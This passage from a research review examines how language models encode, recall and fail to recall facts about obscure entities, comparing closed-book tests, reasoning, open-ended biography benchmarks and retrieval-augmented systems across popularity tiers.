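The smaller Gemma 3 models more often lacked the facts. As the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Calderon and colleagues infer that a larger model stores more but does not necessarily recall better.

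Judging by the paper's own figures, larger models recall more of the facts they have encoded. The 1B model directly recalled about 6 per cent of its encoded facts, the 4B model 24 per cent, the 12B model 37 per cent and the 27B model 47 per cent. Recall failures still rose as a share of all facts, because only encoded facts can count as recall failures and the larger models had encoded far more.

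### Popular and obscure pages

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least viewed fifth. The gap in recall was much wider. The model directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded. Reasoning added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

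Multiplying these rates gives the approximate share of all facts in each group.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Known without reasoning | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Known only with reasoning | 11.2% | 19.0% |
| Encoded, but not known | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| Not encoded | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Without reasoning, the model failed on about 40 per cent of the rare facts. Of the facts it missed, it had not encoded about one in seven, and it could answer nearly half once it reasoned. The rest passed the encoding test, but the model could not recall them with or without reasoning.

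With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recovered 73 per cent of the popular facts it had encoded but not directly recalled, and 55 per cent of the rare ones. Reasoning still produced a larger gain for rare facts because the model had more of them left to recover.

The gap between popular and rare facts was substantially wider in recall than in encoding for 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the 1B, 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. Small models can therefore fail to store many rare facts even if the strongest models do not.

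### Whether the two tests are equally strict

Passing any one of two questions is much easier than passing all of four. If a model has an independent chance *p* of passing each question, its chances of meeting the two standards are

any of two = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

all of four = *p*<sup>4</sup>.

If a model has an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, it will pass at least one of two questions 96 per cent of the time and all of four 41 per cent of the time. It would seem to have stored almost all the facts but to recall less than half of them, even though the original text made no difference to its answers.

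*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned blog post, makes the same objection to the size of the gap between encoding and recall. It argues that the popularity pattern still holds, because a difference in strictness alone would have widened the gap between popular and rare facts in both encoding and recall. But encoding rates near 100 per cent can differ only slightly. Suppose the model has a 93 per cent chance of passing any given question about a popular fact and a 77 per cent chance for a rare one.

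| Chance of passing each question | Any of two | All of four |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (popular facts) | 99.5% | 74.8% |
| 77% (rare facts) | 94.7% | 35.2% |

The any-of-two rates almost match Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates, and the all-of-four rates differ by 40 points. So the gap can be small in encoding and large in recall even if rare facts are equally hard to produce with and without the original text.

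A model that passes one real question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the any-of-two and all-of-four rates are closer together than they would be if the questions were independent. This may be why Gemini 3 Pro's actual recall rates were higher than in the example. The calculation shows that the scoring rules could produce the pattern, but not how much of it they explain.

Separating GPT-5's results by direction makes the comparison somewhat fairer. It passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74 per cent, but all four for only about 65 per cent. Roughly half of its failures to recall encoded facts directly would therefore disappear if the test had no reverse questions. Head-to-Tail asks about each fact in one direction only, so the direct questions are the better guide for such benchmarks. Even the direct results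 require passing both questions, which is harder than passing either one.

Reverse questions do reveal something about storage. When Calderon and colleagues offered four answers to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could evidently recognise many subjects they could not name unaided. However, a model can choose correctly by eliminating wrong options, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of a stored fact than a correct unaided answer.

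When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 50 to as high as 99 per cent, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. Two graders, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 answers. Treating partly correct answers differently hardly changed the profiles. Direct questions have the same answers as the encoding questions, which could make them look easier than reverse questions among encoded facts. But reverse questions were also harder across all facts and within each type of answer.

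They also ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between the two phrasings, which rules out a large difference in average difficulty. A model could still pass different facts under each phrasing while scoring the same on average, so requiring it to pass both could lower its recall rate. None of these checks replaces the any-of-two and all-of-four rules with equally strict ones. Comparing one encoding question with one direct question in each popularity group would make them equally strict.

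The results with reasoning are better evidence of recall failures, because they compare answers to the same four questions, scored by the same rule, with and without reasoning. The model's weights don't change when it reasons, and it has no documents to consult. If it then passes all four questions, it must have stored the fact or enough related facts to work it out. Reasoning let Gemini 3 Pro pass all four questions on 19 per cent of the facts in the least viewed fifth, or nearly half of those it had failed to recall directly. Classifying the other encoded facts as recall failures depends on the encoding test.

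### Clues in the preceding text

The encoding test can also credit a model with facts it hasn't stored if the original text helps it guess. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini to reject answers that were obvious from the text, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg, but subtler clues remain. One question asks for the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money, and the text before the answer gives the band's city, the year it formed and three other members. These details may help a model recall the name Bobby Paterson or guess it by narrowing down the possible names.

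Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 per cent of the facts, so guessing from the text is evidently hard for a model that has stored few facts. A stronger model could make better guesses from the same clues. A direct check would be to test a model on similar passages about events after its training ended. The model's success rate on those passages would show how often it can pass without having stored the fact.

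In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a much smaller clue, only the first token of the correct answer, and let them finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the improvement did not come simply from supplying a first token.

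A correct first token still gives information away. Someone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. For the Olympics question, the wrong token could be the start of "London". They used only questions for which the model was unlikely to produce the correct first token.

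Four models continued more confidently from the correct start in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the models always preferred a correct start they recognised and otherwise chose at random, these rates imply that they recognised between a fifth and a third of the correct starts. This is good evidence that the models store some facts they fail to produce, but many of their correct choices could still be guesses.

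The models also reached many of the same answers by reasoning without any clue. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts on 77 per cent of the questions it had got wrong until it was given the first token, and the 70B version did so on 62 per cent. Sok and colleagues did not divide their questions by popularity, so their results are evidence that recall failures occur, but not that they are more common in the tail.

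### How obscure the rare facts are

Even the least viewed fifth of WikiProfile is far more popular than the tails of some other benchmarks. Every subject has a Wikipedia page, and the facts come from its opening paragraph, where editors usually put the most important information. Most of the 7.5 million titles in IMDb's tail and the 2.7 million scholars in DBLP's have no Wikipedia page. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia for training text. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent and that the results may not apply to other sources.

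*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2 to study much rarer entities. The names of its tail entities appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training text. Another model wrote four-option multiple-choice questions from passages in that text.

| Accuracy | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Ye and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answers are correct. The probe scored 84 per cent on the 7B model's tail questions. Ye and colleagues compare this with the model's own accuracy of 54 per cent and conclude that the model stores rare facts it cannot express.

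The probe detects whether an answer is likely to be right, and it could do this by picking up signs of uncertainty, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has stored the correct answer. For the 32B model, the probe scored 84 per cent on tail questions and 72 per cent on head questions. If the probe measured stored facts, these scores would mean that the model had stored more about entities it had seen once than about the most common ones.

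The multiple-choice scores suggest instead that the facts are missing, because the model only has to recognise the correct answer, not produce it. If the model guesses one in four correctly when it doesn't know, the 7B model recognised about 38 per cent of the tail facts and 82 per cent of the head facts, while the 32B model recognised about 58 and 90 per cent. Asking the model to reason step by step left a similar gap. OLMo 2 is much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro, so a stronger model might store more facts from a single mention, but high encoding rates on Wikipedia's opening paragraphs don't prove that it does.

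### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

A question such as where Oasis first played has no intermediate steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. To find out why it does, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They took 1,000 questions from each of SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question.

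Reasoning raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than simple ones. Gekhman and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gain to better recall and propose two mechanisms for it.

The first way reasoning helps recall is through extra computation, because a model performs more calculations with every token it processes, whatever the token means. To isolate this effect, one test replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. With its normal reasoning, the model scored about 28 and 57 per cent, so the filler produced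 most of the improvement.

Using the filler sentence only once helped less than repeating it, which suggests that the length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. No amount of filler fully matched real reasoning.

The second mechanism is priming, in which related facts help the model reach the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement over repeated attempts and worked better than filler of similar length.

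Recall and inference can be hard to separate, even for a question that looks simple. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first gave the wrong name. It answered correctly after listing the kings in order, and also when given the list without the tenth king. The other names may have helped it recall the answer, but they also let it infer who came next.

Priming can also lead a model to a wrong answer if the related facts are false. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini's final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Part of the gap is probably due to harder questions producing more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the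 same question. False related facts could be a particular problem for tail entities, since a model that can't reliably recall one fact about an obscure person may well get others wrong.

Calderon and colleagues offer further evidence that reasoning helps recall. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. It also made the models more consistent, whereas random variation between attempts would have made them less consistent. But facts that fail both encoding questions are likely to be harder in every respect, so we would expect reasoning to recover fewer of them even if the test measured only difficulty.

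How much reasoning helps recall seems to depend on the model's training. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, they were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less likely to answer correctly almost every time. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that, by default, even models trained to reason do not use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could.

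Reasoning made less difference in a stricter test of obscure facts. Pan and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 models questions on which published accounts conflict, and measured how often a model gave every documented answer. Reasoning raised this rate by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points in models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, and lowered it slightly in the two smallest models. Sometimes a model settled on one account while reasoning and left out another that it had given before.

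### Training a model to recall what it has stored

Further training can improve recall without teaching a model the tested facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers so that it gives them more often. A model that rarely produces the right answer can learn to give it reliably on the first attempt, but the method cannot help if the model never produces that answer.

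Training a model on questions and answers could raise its accuracy by adding new facts rather than by improving recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) controls for this by training on rare facts and testing on common facts with different relations. After training, the model could recall common facts that it previously could not. This is evidence that accuracy on head entities, too, can understate what a model has stored. It does not show whether the same training would help a model recall facts about tail entities.

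## Open-ended prompts and retrieved documents

A closed-book question tests one fact that the benchmark's makers chose. A model might get an obscure composer's birthplace wrong but correctly name the composer's teacher and best-known pieces. To test more of a model's knowledge, some researchers ask it to write about an entity and then check each statement. Others give the model documents before it answers. Scores usually fall from head to tail entities in both kinds of test, but missing knowledge is only one possible reason.

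### Checking what a model chooses to write

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They split each biography into short statements and had people check each one against Wikipedia. A system's score is its precision, the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's precision was 58 per cent overall but fell from 80 per cent for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16 per cent for the rarest. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a study of how to stop models copying protected text, used the same rarity groups and found that Llama 3.1 70B was also much less precise about rare people.

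Precision does not count refusals or omissions, so it favours a model that writes little. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 15 models for a paragraph on each of about 7,900 entities that people had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93 per cent, but it declined to write about 27 per cent of the entities. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came first on a stricter score, which gave a point only for a paragraph without errors and nothing for a refusal.

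About half of these entities had no Wikipedia page, so the test reached further into the tail than *FActScore*. The models made more errors about entities without Wikipedia pages than about those with them. However, Zhao and colleagues dropped any entity for which a web search found no usable page, so the most obscure entities are missing.

### Asking for everything a model knows

*Beyond Questions* introduces BeQu, a benchmark that measures coverage as well as precision. Giordano and Razniewski give a model an entity's name and ask it to list every fact it can about the entity, as triples. They also collect the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Meta's Llama 4 Scout extracts an average of about 110 reference facts per entity from the article and short excerpts of the pages.

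Another model, Gemma 4 26B, acts as the judge. To measure precision, it compares each statement with the ten most relevant passages from the article and web pages, and labels the statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined. Precision is the share of statements that the passages support. To measure coverage, called recall in the paper, the judge compares each reference fact with all the tested model's statements about the entity. Coverage is the share of reference facts that those statements support. If a model makes 20 statements about a village and the passages support 15 of them, its precision is 75 per cent. If those statements support 11 of 110 reference facts, its coverage is 10 per cent.

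Of the 20 models in the main test, Gemini 3 Flash covered the most reference facts, 34.9 per cent, with a precision of 64 per cent. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8 per cent, but covered only 8.9 per cent of the facts.

For three models, Giordano and Razniewski also compared 200 entities from each of their popularity tiers, which they based on the number of Wikidata statements.

| Model | Measure | Head | Torso | Tail |
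|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 38.7% | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 79.2% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 36.2% | 27.7% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 63.0% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 8.1% | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 54.2% | 53.3% | 51.1% |

Each figure comes from a sample of 1,000 statements or reference facts, so its margin of error is up to about three points. GPT-5.4's coverage fell by far more than that between head and tail entities, but the change in its precision could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 therefore left out more about obscure entities without clearly getting more wrong. DeepSeek also left out more, and the share of its statements that failed the check rose from 37 to 49 per cent.

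Another of their tests fits this difference. They asked the same models about 100 entities that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". The right response in each case is an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of the entities, DeepSeek produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced statements about 91.

Llama's flat scores are weak evidence that popularity doesn't affect its performance, because its coverage was very low in every tier. The prompt may partly explain the low coverage. When Giordano and Razniewski asked Llama which relations were relevant to an entity and then asked for each value separately, the harmonic mean of its precision and coverage rose from 0.114 to 0.198. They did not repeat the popularity test with that prompt.

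### Why coverage can understate knowledge in the tail

The standard BeQu prompt may create part of the gap between head and tail entities. The prompt includes a hint that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject, but only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. A model that follows this hint will list fewer facts about an obscure entity even if it could list more. The size of this effect is uncertain, but when Giordano and Razniewski raised the numbers in the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage of a general sample of entities rose from 20.7 to 27.4 per cent. That increase is almost half as large as the model's gap between head and tail entities. Giving the model the same numbers for every entity would remove this problem.

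Coverage also depends on how readily a model answers. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at its lowest reasoning setting and for 15 at its highest. Its coverage rose from 17.2 to 30.6 per cent between those settings, while its precision fell from 85.3 to 76.9 per cent. The model had the same weights at both settings, so at the lowest it must have left out many facts that it could produce. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training caused this difference.

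A statement can fail the precision check without being false. Across all 20 models, the passages contradicted 11.5 per cent of statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2 per cent. To test the judge, Giordano and Razniewski ran the reference facts through the same check. It passed 91.5 per cent of the facts from Wikipedia but only 56.2 per cent of those from the web, partly because some web facts were off-topic and partly because the search missed the relevant passage. Missing evidence could be more common for obscure entities. However, GPT-5.4's precision held up on the same tiers, so missing evidence probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's decline.

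The reference texts make coverage harder to compare across tiers. Twenty pages about a famous city are a small sample of what people have written about it, and they probably repeat its best-known facts. A search for a minor official may return a few detailed records, or pages about somebody else with the same name. For a sample of 100 entities, 20 web pages held only 41 per cent of the information in 200 pages. Comparing models within a tier is safer because all the models are measured against the same reference texts.

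BeQu's tail entities are also far from the most obscure, because its filters remove entities with little on record. One filter uses ratings by Llama 4 Scout, which differed from human ratings by about 0.9 points on average on a five-point scale and were usually higher. Giordano and Razniewski welcome the higher ratings because they let in more obscure entities, but the filter could still favour entities that language models know something about.

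### Giving the model a document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program called a retriever finds text related to a question, and the model receives it with the question. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues tested this on PopQA by adding one Wikipedia paragraph to each question. With the added paragraph, GPT-Neo 2.7B did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without it, even though GPT-3 was probably about 65 times as large.

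GPT-3's accuracy over the whole of PopQA also rose, from 34 to 41 per cent, when it had a paragraph to read. The paragraph corrected GPT-3's answer on 17 per cent of all questions, but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10 per cent.

Most of the harm came from paragraphs that didn't contain the answer. Mallen and colleagues report how often the paragraph included the reference answer for each combination of success and failure. Readers can use these figures to estimate GPT-3's accuracy when the paragraph included the answer and when it didn't.

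| Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Doesn't contain it | 58% | 22% | 10% |

A useless retrieved paragraph cut GPT-3's accuracy by about half. Such paragraphs do more harm on head entities, where they can displace many correct answers, than on tail entities, where GPT-3 had few correct answers to begin with. On questions about the more popular entities, GPT-3 did at least as well without retrieval as with it.

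Mallen and colleagues used this pattern to decide when to search. For each relation, they chose a popularity threshold using a separate set of questions, and retrieved text only for entities below it. The best version, which combined retrieved paragraphs with ones written by GPT-3, answered 46.5 per cent of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points better than any method that treated every question alike.

The threshold depends on both the model and the retriever. GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40 per cent of questions when paired with BM25, a retriever that matches words, while small models needed it for almost all of them. For entities just above GPT-3's threshold, its own answers were at least as reliable as its answers with text from BM25. More stored facts would lower the threshold, and a better retriever would raise it.

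Retrievers can also perform poorly on tail entities. BM25 did better than Contriever, a dense retriever, on PopQA's least popular entities, which fits what Sciavolino and colleagues had found on EntityQuestions. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), a study of entities that dense retrievers tend to miss, concludes that retrieval won't close the gap unless developers first make those entities easier to find.

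Searching also doesn't guarantee an accurate longer answer. In *FActScore*, PerplexityAI could search the web, but its precision for the rarest people was still only half that for the most common. One of its biographies called the baseball player Eric Hacker a league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia listed him as Pitcher of the Week. Min and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on short questions, in which retrieval made accuracy much less dependent on rarity. In *WildHallucinations*, three of four models wrote more error-free paragraphs with web search, but the improvement was small, and the fourth did worse.

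### Wrong answers and retrieval in CRAG

Retrieval can increase both correct and wrong answers, so its apparent benefit depends on the scoring. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives each answer 1 point if it is perfect, 0.5 if it is useful but has minor errors, 0 if it is missing and −1 if it is wrong. A system's truthfulness is its average score over all questions. When a language model does the grading, perfect and useful answers both get 1 point, so truthfulness equals the net score, *A* − *H*.

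CRAG has 4,409 questions about finance, sport, music, film and general knowledge. Some have simple answers, while others require a comparison, several steps or the rejection of a false assumption. Only the 1,984 questions that Yang and colleagues built from databases are sorted by popularity. GPT-4 Turbo answered without documents and then with text from web pages and facts from databases, with these results:

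| GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 21% | 11% | 8% |
| Change with retrieval | −4 points | +7 points | +6 points |
| With retrieval | 17% | 18% | 14% |

Retrieval reduced the gap between head and tail from 13 points to 3, partly by lowering the head score. These figures are imprecise because the test used a random 30 per cent of the benchmark, or about 200 questions per tier. Based on GPT-4 Turbo's overall rates of right and wrong answers, the margin of error for each tier is about 9 points without documents and 12 with them. The changes in score are somewhat more certain than these margins suggest because both tests used the same questions, but chance could still account for much of the change. The main reason to believe the pattern is that it matches the result from PopQA, which had many more questions.

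Over the whole test set, including questions without tiers, retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 33.5 to 43.6 per cent. But it also raised the model's hallucination rate from 13.5 to 30.1 per cent, so truthfulness fell from 20.0 to 13.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra hallucinations to irrelevant search results, which led the model to give wrong answers where it might otherwise have said "I don't know".

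Yang and colleagues estimate that the 50 web pages collected for each question contained the answer to 93 per cent of the questions people had written from web pages and 74 per cent of those built from databases. They add that searches usually find fewer of the answers for torso and tail entities. A low score on tail entities with web search may therefore mean that the search did not find the answer.

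### What a score with retrieval measures

The accuracy of a model with documents depends on three things. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the documents contain the answer, *u* the model's accuracy on those questions, and *v* its accuracy on the rest. Then

*A* = *r* × *u* + (1 − *r*) × *v*.

For GPT-3 on PopQA, *r* was 42 per cent, *u* was 84 per cent and *v* was 10 per cent, which gives an accuracy of 41 per cent. If the retriever had always found the answer and *u* had stayed the same, accuracy would have been 84 per cent with no change to GPT-3's weights. The score therefore measures the retriever and GPT-3 together. Even *v* is a poor measure of parametric knowledge, because GPT-3 would have scored 22 per cent on the same questions without the useless paragraphs.

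In *KARLA*, Crespin and colleagues trained models to request facts from a database while generating text. They tested Qwen3 models on the long-tail part of PopQA, replacing ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles.

| Accuracy on long-tail PopQA | Without the database | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.3% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3% | 80.6% |

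The largest model was 11 points more accurate than the smallest without the database, but only two points more accurate with it. The database, YAGO, draws mainly on Wikidata, the source of PopQA's questions, so it probably contained most of the answers. A score of about 80 per cent on these tail entities shows that even a very small model can learn to look up a fact, but it is very weak evidence of how many facts the model has stored.

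Retrieval can even make tail questions easier than head questions. In *KERAG*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a system around Llama 3.1 70B that retrieves most of what a database records about an entity, filters out irrelevant relations and reasons over the rest. They tested it on 375 DBpedia questions from each tier of Head-to-Tail. The system's truthfulness was 81.6 per cent on head questions, 87.2 on torso questions and 89.1 on tail questions.

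The system searched the same database from which the questions came, and it retrieved the answer about 95 per cent of the time. Its performance clearly did not drop towards the tail, and the difference between head and tail was only slightly larger than chance would explain. The researchers suggest that famous entities are harder for the system because the database holds so many facts about them and because their names can be ambiguous. On CRAG, the system's truthfulness was about 53 per cent in every tier. GPT-4o and an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B still did worse towards the tail when they could query the databases, so access to the facts was not enough to remove the gap.

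Search also failed to remove the accuracy gap between popular and less popular entities for newer models. In *CRAG-MM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about objects in photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. They tested commercial systems that combined GPT-5, Gemini or Claude Sonnet with web search. The GPT-5 system did best, answering 63 per cent of single questions correctly and 31 per cent incorrectly. The systems had more trouble with less popular entities partly because there was less information to find, and partly because those entities were harder to recognise. If a system mistakes one rare plant for another, it will search for the wrong plant, and its answer won't show what the model knows about the right one.

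A model's stored facts can affect its answer even when it has the right document. Crespin and colleagues tested this by giving entities the facts of others of the same type, so that Paris might have the population and area of London. They put the altered facts in the prompt of Qwen3 4B and counted an answer as correct only if it matched them. Accuracy was 89.1 per cent for the least popular quarter of entities, 93.2 and 92.3 for the next two quarters, and 77.8 for the most popular. In some of its errors on famous entities, the model gave the real fact from memory instead of the one in the prompt. The lower score for the most popular entities therefore partly reflects that the model had stored more facts about them.
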